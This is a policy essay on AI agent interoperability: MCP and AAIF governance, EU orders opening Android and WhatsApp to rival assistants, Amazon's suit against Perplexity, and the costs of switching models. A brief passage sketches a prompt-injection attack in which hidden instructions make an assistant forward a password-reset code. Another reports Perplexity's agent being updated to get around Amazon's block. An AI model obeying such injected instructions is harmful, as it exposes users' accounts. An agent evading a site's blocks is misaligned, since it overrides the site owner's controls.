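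If the AAIF used the CNCF's formula with its present members, its board would have 8 platinum seats, 3 gold, 3 silver and 4 others. The platinum companies would have 8 of the 18 votes and would need votes from other seats for a majority. The CNCF's platinum members may well have a majority, because any number of companies can join that tier, but they can't keep a competitor from joining. The CNCF also has a separate advisory body for organizations that use its software without selling it, and its charter names neutrality as a value. The AAIF's charter has no equivalent of either.

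*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) defends the AAIF as open and community-driven. Nalley works for AWS and chairs the AAIF's board. The technical committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch, and members of every tier can join working groups on subjects such as identity and security. A small company can put its ideas forward through these groups, but their proposals go to the board and the technical committee, where the platinum companies have nearly all the votes.

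### Who decides what MCP contains

MCP's maintainers make its decisions without going through the AAIF's board. Maintainers look after particular parts of the project, such as a software kit for one programming language, and six core maintainers steer the specification. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. The project calls their role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking open-source title for a leader who has the final say and serves no fixed term.

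The rules give maintainer roles to individuals, who keep them if they change jobs, and reserve none for any company. However, Bucknall and colleagues found that all the lead and core maintainers worked for the AAIF's eight platinum companies. Three of these maintainers also sat on the AAIF's technical committee, including its chair and co-chair.

Only MCP's two lead maintainers can propose a change to its governance rules, but LF Projects and two-thirds of the core maintainers must also approve it. The leads can prevent reform by proposing nothing, but they can't carry it out alone. They could, however, replace core maintainers who disagreed with them. Bucknall and colleagues slightly overstate the leads' control when they conclude that just two people can make any decision to widen representation.

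The MCP project compares its hierarchy to those of Python and PyTorch, but both limit their leaders more than MCP does. A large majority of PyTorch's core maintainers can remove the lead maintainer, while MCP has no procedure for this. Python's founder stepped down as leader for life in 2018, and an elected council replaced him. Kubernetes, the CNCF's best-known project, has a seven-member committee that active contributors elect for two-year terms.

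Bucknall and colleagues are concerned that the leads could favour their employers' products, block a feature that would help competitors, or reject a security measure their employers dislike. They don't allege that anyone has abused this authority, nor do they assess whether MCP's decisions have been good for its users.

### A proposal that would help a competitor

Suppose Leila works for a startup whose assistant competes with Claude and ChatGPT. She wants MCP to define a standard way for one assistant, with a user's permission, to read what another remembers about that user. Such a standard would help her company win customers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

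Leila can write the proposal without joining the AAIF or paying anyone, but she then needs a sponsor to take it through review. The Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement of the rules says that maintainers and core maintainers look through proposals to decide which to sponsor. If nobody sponsors hers, it goes no further, even without a vote against it. If she finds a sponsor, the core maintainers discuss the proposal at one of their fortnightly meetings and vote. The lead maintainers can still veto it, though under the rules they should explain their reasons publicly.

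If this fails, Leila has other options:

| What she could try | Who can start it | Who must approve | Who else can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the specification | Anyone who finds a sponsor | The core maintainers | The lead maintainers |
| Changing MCP's governance rules | Only the lead maintainers | Two-thirds of the core maintainers, then LF Projects | Nobody |
| Bringing a rival protocol into the AAIF | Anyone | Five of the eight technical committee members, then the governing board | Anthropic, Block or OpenAI, during the three-year period |
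| Publishing her own version of MCP | Anyone | Nobody | Nobody |

The maintainers could have good reasons to refuse, since memories contain private information that a badly designed feature could expose to a malicious server. An outsider would find it hard to tell a refusal on those grounds from one meant to protect ChatGPT, so a conflict-of-interest policy would help. Bucknall and colleagues found no such policy at the AAIF.

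Winning the vote wouldn't be enough for Leila either, because the protocol is voluntary. OpenAI could keep supporting the rest of MCP and leave memory sharing out of ChatGPT. Governance therefore matters most for features that Leila's company could use without her competitors' help, such as a better way to log in to an inventory system. To get access to a competitor's data, she would probably need a law like the one that opened bank accounts.

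### How the Internet's engineers choose their leaders

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most Internet protocols, has no members and does not sell seats. Anyone can join a working group. The groups decide by rough consensus, which a chair often judges by asking people to hum. The chair must also make sure that the group has dealt with objections.

A nominating committee fills most of the senior posts at the IETF. Each year the IETF fills ten voting seats on the committee by drawing at random from volunteers who have taken part regularly, for instance by attending three of the last five meetings. No more than two of the ten may have the same employer. Most of the leaders the committee appoints serve two-year terms. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition to remove a leader, the IETF draws another committee at random, which can remove the leader if three-quarters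 of its members vote to do so.

A large company can't be sure of choosing the leaders of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), however many engineers it employs, and participants can remove a leader who seems to be working for an employer's benefit. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has no similar safeguards.

Influence within the IETF is still uneven. One study that Bucknall and colleagues cite found the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32–42% of draft documents between 2010 and 2019. Companies can pay engineers to work on standards full-time, while a small non-profit may struggle to send anyone to three meetings. Critics also say a confrontational style of argument drives some people away. These problems mostly affect who writes the standards. The random draw and the recall procedure limit what the leaders can do with their positions, which would be useful even if a few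 companies kept doing much of the writing.

### Speed, security and the freedom to leave

Defenders of MCP's structure can say that a young protocol needs quick decisions and a consistent design. The proposal for the amendment rules discussed a 30-day comment period, but the MCP project chose five days because its core maintainers already met every two weeks. The committees behind OSI, TCP/IP's old rival, show how slow a more inclusive process can be. But the IETF let anyone take part while its protocols were beating OSI, so an open process need not be slow. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that the AAIF's three-year veto is the only one of these arrangements with an end date.

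MCP Apps is the best evidence that the present system can serve competitors. This extension, released in January 2026, lets a tool show an interactive form or chart inside a conversation. According to Nalley, OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together from OpenAI's own software and an independent project called MCP-UI. Developers can now write one interface for both ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic evidently did not use its influence to keep OpenAI's ideas out. However, OpenAI has an employee among the core maintainers and a seat on the AAIF's board, while a startup has neither.

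Concentrated authority could also help security, because a few leaders can insist on a safer design before too many people depend on the old one. MCP's record is mixed. In March 2025 the project introduced a way for applications to register themselves with servers. A study of real servers later found flaws in how 96.6% of those tested handled this registration. The project moved to a safer method in November, within eight months of introducing the first, but this did not eliminate the problem because it kept the old method as a fallback for existing software.

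A second case shows how a security decision can also determine who does the work. In April 2026 the company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits pass commands from an application's settings straight to the user's computer. An attacker who could alter those settings could run any program on that computer. One proposed fix would have let applications launch only verified servers. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the settings are trustworthy, and that application developers are responsible for protecting them. The fix would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer updated it, so there was a real case against it. But the decision left thousands of developers, who had no vote on it, to protect their own applications.

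Anyone who dislikes such decisions can copy the specification and start a rival version, known as a fork. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a fork of MCP could compete. Many of the companies that might back one already support MCP through the AAIF. IBM's experience with its own agent protocol also suggests that their doubt is justified.

A fork might do better if it added to MCP without changing what already works. Leila's application could connect to every existing MCP server and offer extra features on servers that supported them. MCP's maintainers would then have a reason to adopt popular additions before the two versions diverged. The threat of a fork is strongest when it comes from a company with many users. Developers would have to pay attention if Microsoft or Google forked MCP, but they could easily ignore a startup's version. People who use an assistant but don't write software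 can't fork anything, though MCP's design may determine how well the assistant protects their email.

### NIST and the formal standards bodies

Governments have so far worked mostly on issues surrounding the industry's protocols. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its early work includes a concept paper on how agents should prove their identity and their authority to act, and a request for comments on agent security. By October, NIST had also joined the AAIF as an associate member, which is free and carries no vote.

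The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, published requirements and evaluation methods for agents in March 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, is also developing agent standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a committee on AI, but its published standards are not specifically about agents. Bucknall and colleagues warn that formal standards bodies risk falling behind if they keep to their usual procedures, because companies can make a protocol the standard by adopting it.

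Public bodies can influence a protocol without voting on it. The technology for encrypting websites was in place by 2000, but half of the most popular sites still did not use it by default in 2017. Bucknall and colleagues credit its spread to free security certificates, browser warnings, and a US order that all federal websites support encryption by the end of 2016. A government could similarly refuse to let its agents use uncertified MCP servers. Companies that wanted its business would then have to meet the requirement, whatever MCP's maintainers preferred. Somebody would first have to define what a certified server must do, and NIST's work on identity and authority could supply part of that definition.

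## Rival AI assistants on Android and WhatsApp

An assistant can fully support MCP and A2A and still be unable to read the screen of the phone it runs on. The protocols connect an assistant to services whose owners want the connection, but the companies that own phone software and messaging apps often have their own assistants. In June and July 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to accommodate rival assistants on WhatsApp and Google to do the same on Android phones. In August, an American appeals court lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's shopping agent out of Amazon accounts, which suggests that agents may sometimes gain access to a closed platform without a regulator's help.

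### What an assistant needs from a phone

Suppose Jonas notices while kneading dough that he has run out of eggs. He says a wake word, and his phone responds even though its screen is off. The assistant finds his shopping list in one app and a message from his partner asking for milk in another. It opens the supermarket's app in the background, fills the basket and asks him to confirm the order. To do this, the assistant has to be able to detect the wake word at any time, read data from other apps, operate those apps, and keep running while he does something else.

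An ordinary app can do little of this. Android keeps apps apart so that a malicious game, for example, can't read a banking app or press its buttons. An assistant therefore needs exceptions, and Google decides who gets them. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, many of the key features were available almost exclusively to Gemini, Google's own assistant.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that a gap at any one stage makes competition with Gemini unrealistic. Jonas has little use for an assistant that can plan the order but can't open the supermarket's app. If the supermarket ran an MCP server, the assistant could order over the web without the app, but it still couldn't detect the wake word or read the message about the milk.

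An assistant also has to reach people. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones, and Google uses those phones to distribute Gemini. WhatsApp is another route, because people can message an assistant there as they would a friend, without installing anything else. Luzia, a small Spanish assistant, launched on WhatsApp in April 2023.

### The Android decision of July 2026

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other companies the same access to Android's features that its own services have. The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what this means for AI services, published draft measures in April and adopted the final ones on July 16. The measures are binding, but this type of decision does not find that Google broke the law or impose a fine.

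The decision covers 11 features:

| What the assistant needs | Features that Google must open | Features for which Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| A way for the user to start it | Long press on the home button; wake word | None |
| Knowledge of what the user is doing | Data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on context; live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Stored data; suggestions based on context |
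| The ability to act | Tasks that other apps offer to assistants; control of apps through their screens; phone settings | All three |
| Computing resources | AI models already on the phone; the assistant's own models; running in the background | None |

The final decision lists 11 features, down from 13 in the April draft. Wolters Kluwer counts 12 because it treats access to Google's own apps as a separate feature, but the decision includes access to Gmail, Calendar, Maps and other Google apps in the feature for tasks that apps offer to assistants. The other feature removed from the list concerned proactive suggestions. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* says the draft would have let any app contribute to these suggestions. Under the final version, rival assistants can still make their own, such as showing a user their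 flight number when someone asks them for it.

An assistant can act inside an app in two ways, only one of which requires the developer's cooperation. The developer can choose specific tasks to offer assistants, such as "send a message" or "create a note". With screen automation, the assistant instead uses the app's ordinary buttons in a hidden window, so the developer doesn't have to build anything. Google had reserved its version of screen automation, Computer Control, for its own services.

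Google must provide all of this for free, including on phones made by other companies. It can't limit access to rivals that the user has chosen as the default assistant, or add unnecessary settings and steps. The WhatsApp connection for outside messaging apps has no comparable protection, and its opt-in setting has kept it small. When Google adds a function to any of the 11 features, it must also release it to rivals at the same time as to its own services. Without that rule, a rival could spend a year catching up with a version of Gemini that Google had already replaced.

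Phone makers may still choose which assistant is preinstalled and set as the default, and they may take money for that placement. A rival can therefore have the same technical access as Gemini and still depend on Jonas to look for it, install it and give it permission.

The features are due in Android 18, by August 1, 2027 at the latest. Google has until August 1, 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, so that a user could call one for shopping and another for music. The draft had set deadlines in early 2027.

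A second decision on the same day requires Google to share anonymized data from its search engine with competing search services from January 2027, and AI chatbots that offer search are eligible, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google may charge for this data under a set formula, but access to the Android features is free.

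### Who certifies Google's competitors

When the proceedings opened, Google's competition counsel, Clare Kelly, said that further rules could compromise users' privacy and security, and that competitors' complaints often drove such rules. The security concern is serious. A stranger could send Jonas a message with hidden instructions for his assistant to open his email, find a password-reset code and forward it. An assistant that can read messages and operate apps might follow them. Malicious MCP servers exploit the same weakness, but here the assistant can reach everything on the phone.

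Gemini faces this danger too, so the danger doesn't justify reserving the features for Gemini. But Google can test and repair its own assistant, while it knows much less about an app from a newly founded company.

The Commission allowed Google to require certification for five features. The criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory, may cover only privacy, security and integrity, and can't include commercial conditions. Google must publish draft terms by February 1, 2027 and final terms by May 1, when it must also start taking applications. Each applicant is entitled to a decision within four weeks, so a company that applies on May 1 should have its decision two months before the features are due.

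Wolters Kluwer objects that the five features are the ones a competitor needs most, because they let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it. Google, or a certifier it has approved, decides who gets them. Google can also revoke a certification, and it appoints the body that hears appeals. Some criteria are hard to test. For example, reasonable engineers could disagree about whether an assistant meets the requirement to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google may also suspend a certified assistant based on a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate harm, but the decision doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be.

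The Commission had been stricter with Apple. In its earlier decision on connecting other companies' devices to iPhones, it wrote that the choice of who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely explanation for the change is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than those devices. That seems right, and it is a good reason for a stricter check, because an assistant that follows a stranger's instructions could empty a bank account, while faulty earbuds are only a nuisance.

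It is a weaker reason for putting Google in charge of the check. In British and European open banking, a financial regulator decides which companies are fit to handle account data, and banks such as Barclays have to accept its decision. The Commission could have given certification to a similar independent body. Its arrangement includes independent certifiers, but their independence is doubtful if Google can choose among them. If the terms Google publishes in 2027 consist of specific tests, a refused company can show that it passed. If they repeat phrases like "adequately hardened", the Commission may face years of argument about compliance, as it did over Microsoft's server documentation.

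Outsiders will also find it harder to notice problems early. The draft required Google to supply public versions of its monthly progress reports. The final decision requires a public version only of the last report on each feature, though the Commission may ask for public versions of the others. The final decision also replaces several requirements to open a particular API with requirements to provide a result. Google can change its technology without breaking these rules, but competitors will find it harder to test whether Google is complying.

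### How Meta closed WhatsApp to rival assistants

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through its Business API, for instance to answer customers' questions. Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. Schrepel (2026) recounts in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* that the AI assistant Luzia joined in 2023, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2024, and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, these assistants paid nothing for their replies to users.

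On October 15, 2025, Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose AI assistants from the WhatsApp Business API. A hotel could still use a chatbot to answer its guests, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT through the API. The ban took full effect on January 15, 2026 and left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp. OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft withdrew their assistants.

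Italy's competition authority had meanwhile ordered Meta to suspend the ban there. Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* reports that Meta complied but began charging €0.0572 per reply. In March, Meta extended this approach to the rest of the European Economic Area, charging €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message depending on the country, according to Dataconomy.

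| Period | Terms for rival assistants in most of the European Economic Area |
|---|---|
| November 2024 to mid-October 2025 | Open, with free replies |
| Mid-January to March 10, 2026 | Banned |
| March 11 to May 12, 2026 | Open, at €0.0490 to €0.1323 per reply |
| Since May 13, 2026 | Open, with free replies |

At those rates, someone who asks an assistant 10 questions a day would receive at least 300 replies a month, costing the provider between €14.70 and €39.69. A standard ChatGPT subscription costs about $20 a month, and most people who use assistants pay nothing. If the assistant splits each answer into three short messages, as people do in chats, the cost triples. Sending fewer, longer replies would save money, but even one reply per question would probably cost more than a free service earns from a regular user.

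The Commission reached a similar conclusion. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, so access remained blocked in practice. Meta then offered a month of free access in May, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, including free replies. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest.

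### The case against Meta and its defence

Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act opens WhatsApp to other messaging services, not to AI assistants on the Business API, so the European Commission relied on the general ban on abusing a dominant position. The Commission's theory, set out in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), is that WhatsApp appears to have dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023, and that Meta was using that position to favour Meta AI in the separate market for AI assistants. That market is young, and if people settle on Meta AI because it is the only assistant in an app they open every day, a final ruling years later might come too late to bring competitors back.

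The case resembles the one about Microsoft's servers, in which the court asked whether access was indispensable. But Microsoft had never given rivals full access to the protocols they wanted, whereas Meta had built the Business API for other companies and had already let assistants use it. This difference matters because the EU's highest court had ruled in 2025, in a case about Google's software for cars, that refusing access to a platform built for others can be illegal even if access is not indispensable.

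This matters because indispensability would be hard to prove. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, but it had many more users on its own website and app. Meta argued that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that they strained its systems, and that the fee had restored real access. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected all three in the full decision, which it published in October.

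Schrepel asks more broadly whether inviting others to use something should limit the owner's right to close it or charge for it later. If it does, a company designing a new API may keep it closed from the start. That would be a loss for developers, since WhatsApp became useful to Luzia only because Meta had opened it voluntarily. A company can reduce the risk by setting a price and clear limits when it opens an API, which gives developers fair warning. Meta instead changed the terms after several assistants had gained users on WhatsApp, and it exempted its own assistant.

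Meta's public defence was that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free. "This is regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay," it said in a statement carried by ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). This was only partly fair at the time, because businesses paid for some kinds of messages, such as advertising, but a hotel's replies to its guests were also free. The complaint has become stronger since October 1, when Meta started charging all other businesses for replies, so the hotel now pays for them while ChatGPT does not. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) explains the change.

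The order settles only the temporary price. Schrepel points out that the Commission had never before set a price of zero in an order against an abuse of dominance, and that it left open what fee would be lawful. Charging assistants the same rate as hotels could burden assistants more, because an assistant might answer 300 questions for someone who pays nothing, while a hotel might answer three before taking a €300 booking. A fee based on Meta's cost of carrying a message would be easier to defend than the customer-service rate.

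Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order, and as of mid-October Meta was still listing replies in the European Economic Area as free. Since October 15 assistants have also been able to reply to users in Türkiye for free, but Meta charges for replies in Brazil. Elsewhere its terms bar general-purpose assistants unless the law requires Meta to accept them, so a startup can reach WhatsApp users in Portugal but not in a country whose authorities have taken no action.

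The Commission had last used this power in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom. Its order to Meta came unusually quickly, less than eight months after Meta's announcement. By comparison, more than nine years passed between Sun's first letter to Microsoft and the Samba agreement. The speed was partly because Meta only had to restore terms it had recently offered, which took no new engineering. Google, by contrast, has to build and document new access to Android. If it uses all the time it has, its rivals will wait more than a year after the decision.

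### The argument that agents can open any platform

Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that closed platforms are losing their protection whether or not regulators act. The first of their two reasons is that language models can translate between data formats. If one booking system stores a guest's full name and another stores the first name and surname separately, a model can work out how the fields correspond and write a small program to convert them. That program can run repeatedly without the model. Developers used to write such converters by hand, and many systems were never connected because nobody thought the converters worth building.

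The second reason is that agents can use websites made for people. A company that refuses to offer an API still has to show its customers buttons and forms. On WebArena, a test that uses copies of ordinary websites, agents' success rate rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the 78% that people achieve. Marro and Torr conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent can replicate anything a person can do on a computer. They call the result universal interoperability.

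In Katz and Shapiro's terms, an agent is an adapter that a small company can build without the large company's consent, like the one Honeywell built for IBM's software. Earlier adapters worked for one product and often broke when it changed. An agent can adapt to a redesigned page and work on thousands of websites. If Marro and Torr are right, a dominant company can no longer protect its position by refusing to agree on a standard.

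The argument is convincing about cost, but a skilled agent still needs permission. WebArena measures whether an agent can use websites that don't try to block it. On Android, Jonas can use the supermarket's app himself, but his assistant can't, however capable it is, unless Android lets one app press another's buttons. A company can release its own laptop browser with the agent built in, but on a phone the agent has to work within an operating system that belongs to Google or Apple.

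An agent in Jonas's laptop browser might read and answer his WhatsApp messages through WhatsApp's website, if WhatsApp didn't detect and block it. But the agent would reach only Jonas, who had already installed it. When Meta banned Luzia and ChatGPT, they lost their place in WhatsApp as contacts that millions of people could write to, and a browser agent would not restore that.

Websites can also try to block agents. Marro and Torr mention AI Labyrinth, a Cloudflare tool that leads suspected AI crawlers through pages of nonsense, and they expect harder tests for telling people from machines. But a test that stops a good agent will also annoy or stop some customers. Marro and Torr accept that platforms have to recover the cost of serving agents, and they want agents to respect usage limits and fees. This narrows their claim considerably, because if agents must pay whatever fee a platform sets,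 Meta could have kept assistants out with the fee it charged in March.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon says it blocked Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within a day that got around the block. Amazon sued that November, complaining that Comet did not reveal when an agent was shopping and that it sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Amazon also has a commercial interest in the case, because it sells advertisements to reach shoppers and an agent may ignore them.

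Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and on a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026, a district court found that Amazon would probably succeed and barred Comet's assistant from Amazon accounts.

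The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, lifted that injunction on August 4. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes:

1. The user asks the assistant to find a product.
2. The browser on the user's own computer requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
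3. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions, such as where to click, and the browser carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court held that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity probably did not violate the law. The claim under California law failed for the same reason. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has returned to the district court.

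The ruling supports Marro and Torr on one point, since a website in the western United States will now find it hard to use hacking law against an agent that runs on its customer's own computer. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. It could close the accounts of people who shop with Comet, but it would lose business that other shops would welcome. It can also keep improving its technical blocks, because the court did not order it to give Comet access.

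Some AI companies run the agent's browser on their own servers, which contact the shop directly. These agents may have less legal protection, because their situation is closer to an earlier case in which the same court found a company liable for accessing Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the new ruling did not overturn that precedent and that Perplexity still faces other legal questions. For now the law favours companies that can persuade people to install a browser, and Google and Microsoft already have one on most computers.

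Agents could also become a new control point. If millions of people let one agent choose where to buy groceries, supermarkets will need to be on good terms with its maker, much as shops now need to appear in Google's results. Marro and Torr acknowledge this danger and recommend open-source agents and public records of how an agent chose between services. The records would help outsiders detect favouritism but would not give supermarkets another way to reach those customers.

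### Who gains from compulsory access

Ribera mentioned Europe's roughly 6,700 AI startups when announcing the order against Meta. Few of them make general-purpose assistants, so it's hard to tell from that number who will use WhatsApp. Half of the companies that complained were American, but not necessarily large. Poke, one of the small assistants Ribera named, comes from a Californian startup.

WhatsApp matters most to startups that depend on it to reach users. When Meta closed the WhatsApp Business API, ChatGPT lost a convenient extra channel, whereas such a startup could have lost most of its users. A fee would also hurt the startup more, since OpenAI could afford to pay for a while to keep people in the habit of using ChatGPT. But once access is free for everyone, the startup has to compete with ChatGPT inside WhatsApp, and most people will probably choose ChatGPT because they already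 know the name.

Large companies have a clearer advantage on Android. To use all 11 features well, a developer needs engineers who can connect an assistant to hundreds of apps, defend it against hidden instructions and get it certified. OpenAI can spread that cost over very many users. Free access to the models already on the phone helps a startup that can't train its own, but makes it dependent on a model that Google controls.

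Even if only large companies benefit from equal access, control becomes less concentrated. Suppose Gemini handles 80% of requests to assistants on Android, ChatGPT 15%, and five small assistants 1% each. The HHI is 0.66. If equal access brings Gemini down to 50% and ChatGPT up to 45%, the index falls to 0.45, although the two companies still handle 95% of requests and the small assistants have gained nothing. Jonas would have a real alternative to Gemini, and Google would have to treat him better to keep him.

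Regulators could design access rules to favour smaller companies. The EU's Data Act, which lets people share data from connected devices, bars gatekeepers such as Microsoft from receiving that data. On WhatsApp, the Commission could eventually allow a fee but exempt each provider's first few million replies a month. Luzia would then pay little or nothing, while OpenAI would pay for most of its traffic, so Meta would have much less reason to complain about subsidizing the largest companies.

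A discount of this kind would lower only one of the costs of running a small assistant. Many developers of small assistants rent their models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so they pay a larger competitor for each answer even when WhatsApp delivers it for free.

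## AI models: compatible interfaces and the ease of switching

A company that rents a model from OpenAI for its small assistant depends less on OpenAI if it can easily rent from another developer. Switching is technically simple because many developers accept requests in the same format, and companies called routers forward each request to whichever model the buyer chooses. Even so, buyers tend to stay with developers they already use, and a few developers receive most of the money.

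### How a buyer changes models

A small company might use software that reads insurance claims and drafts replies. For each claim, the software sends an AI developer a request with the model's name, some instructions and the text of the claim. OpenAI introduced this request format for its chat models in 2023. Google, DeepSeek and many others now accept it too. As with Honeywell's program for running IBM software, they did not need the agreement of their rival or a standards body. A programmer at the claims company can try DeepSeek's model by changing the web address, the access key and the model's name.

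The common format leaves out some of each developer's features, so a program that relies on OpenAI's own web search or file storage takes longer to move to another developer's model.

With a router, a company needs only one account to use hundreds of models. The company can also name a backup for when its usual model is down. If several hosts (companies that run models on their own or rented computers) offer the same model, the router can choose among them by price or speed. In late 2025, OpenRouter, the leading router, charged customers a 5.5% fee on credit purchases (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*).

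A router that handled everyone's requests could become a control point. This risk looks small for now, because routers also accept the common format and OpenRouter has competitors. Sacra's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* lists LiteLLM, Vercel and Merge among them. Security is a more immediate problem. In March 2026, an attack on LiteLLM's software allegedly exposed three terabytes of customer data at Mercor, a LiteLLM user.

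### What does not carry over

The claims company has built and negotiated a good deal around its current model:

| What the company has | What happens when it changes models |
|---|---|
| Tuned prompts | The text moves, but wording that suited the old model may produce worse answers from the new one |
| A test suite | The sample claims still work, but staff must run them again and check the scoring |
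| A fine-tuned version, with extra training on its own claims | A closed model's version stays with the developer, so the company must pay to train another |
| Stored memory and files | The company must export or rebuild them |
| Security approvals | Its insurance clients must approve a new company that will handle their data |
| Bundled discounts | It loses a lower price, or still owes the minimum it promised to spend |

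The test suite also makes it easier to switch models later. A company with 500 sample claims and known correct answers can judge a new model in an afternoon instead of guessing.

Contracts can remove much of the ease of switching that a common format provides. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce or end their use with little or no notice. The company is moving business customers to multi-year contracts they can't cancel, which offer discounts in return for minimum spending. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, or roughly four months of sales at its first-half rate. Most of its future revenue therefore still depended on customers choosing to stay.

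### What buyers did in 2025

Developers charge by the token, which here means a word or part of a word. Demirer and colleagues used OpenRouter's public pages to collect hosts' prices and the number of tokens each model processed on the router. Their daily usage data run from January to December 2025. They also used Microsoft's records of which models companies called through Azure, its cloud service, from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four economists work at Microsoft and a third is affiliated with Amazon. Both companies sell access to models.

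Comparing prices across models would say little about how buyers respond to price, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. The study instead compared hosts of the same downloadable model on the same day. In simplified form, it estimated

log Q = −1.11 × log P + host's speed and capacity + model-and-day effect + model-and-host effect

Q is the number of tokens a host processes for a model in a day, and P is the price the host charges. The model-and-day effect removes anything that changes demand for the whole model, such as a competitor's launch. The model-and-host effect removes lasting differences between hosts, such as reliability. The remaining variation comes from hosts changing their prices relative to one another. With an elasticity of −1.11, a host that cuts its price by 10% processes about 12% more tokens, so its revenue barely rises.

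That is a weak response, given that the hosts offer the same model on a service designed for switching. Buyers evidently care about more than price, since otherwise a small price cut would win nearly all of them, and hosts do differ a lot in speed. The estimate covers only short-run changes, and OpenRouter's software made some of the choices. It also leaves out closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run, so it doesn't measure how many buyers would leave Claude if its price rose.

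Other results from Demirer and colleagues also suggest that price was not decisive. Downloadable models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell to 25% by December. The benchmarks may not have captured differences in quality, or buyers may have worried about privacy and support.

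Many buyers stayed with the same developer when they changed models. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different group of buyers, with 11% of business teams changing model providers in a year and 66% upgrading to a newer model from a provider they already had.

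In the Azure records, the share of companies using a single model fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than half in mid-2025. But most companies that used several models still did over 90% of their work with one, so they were probably experimenting with the others. OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time, so many of these companies were choosing between two OpenAI models. The figures are therefore little evidence of how many companies used models from competing developers.

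### Shares in late 2026

Three newer sources measure different parts of the market. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates what businesses spend on AI. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which leads in its figures. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, uses payments by American businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card and bill-payment company. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers the router's own traffic. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that OpenRouter's buyers are mostly application developers who want to be able to switch between models.

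| Source | What it measures | Result | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Business spending on model APIs, 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Consumer subscriptions |
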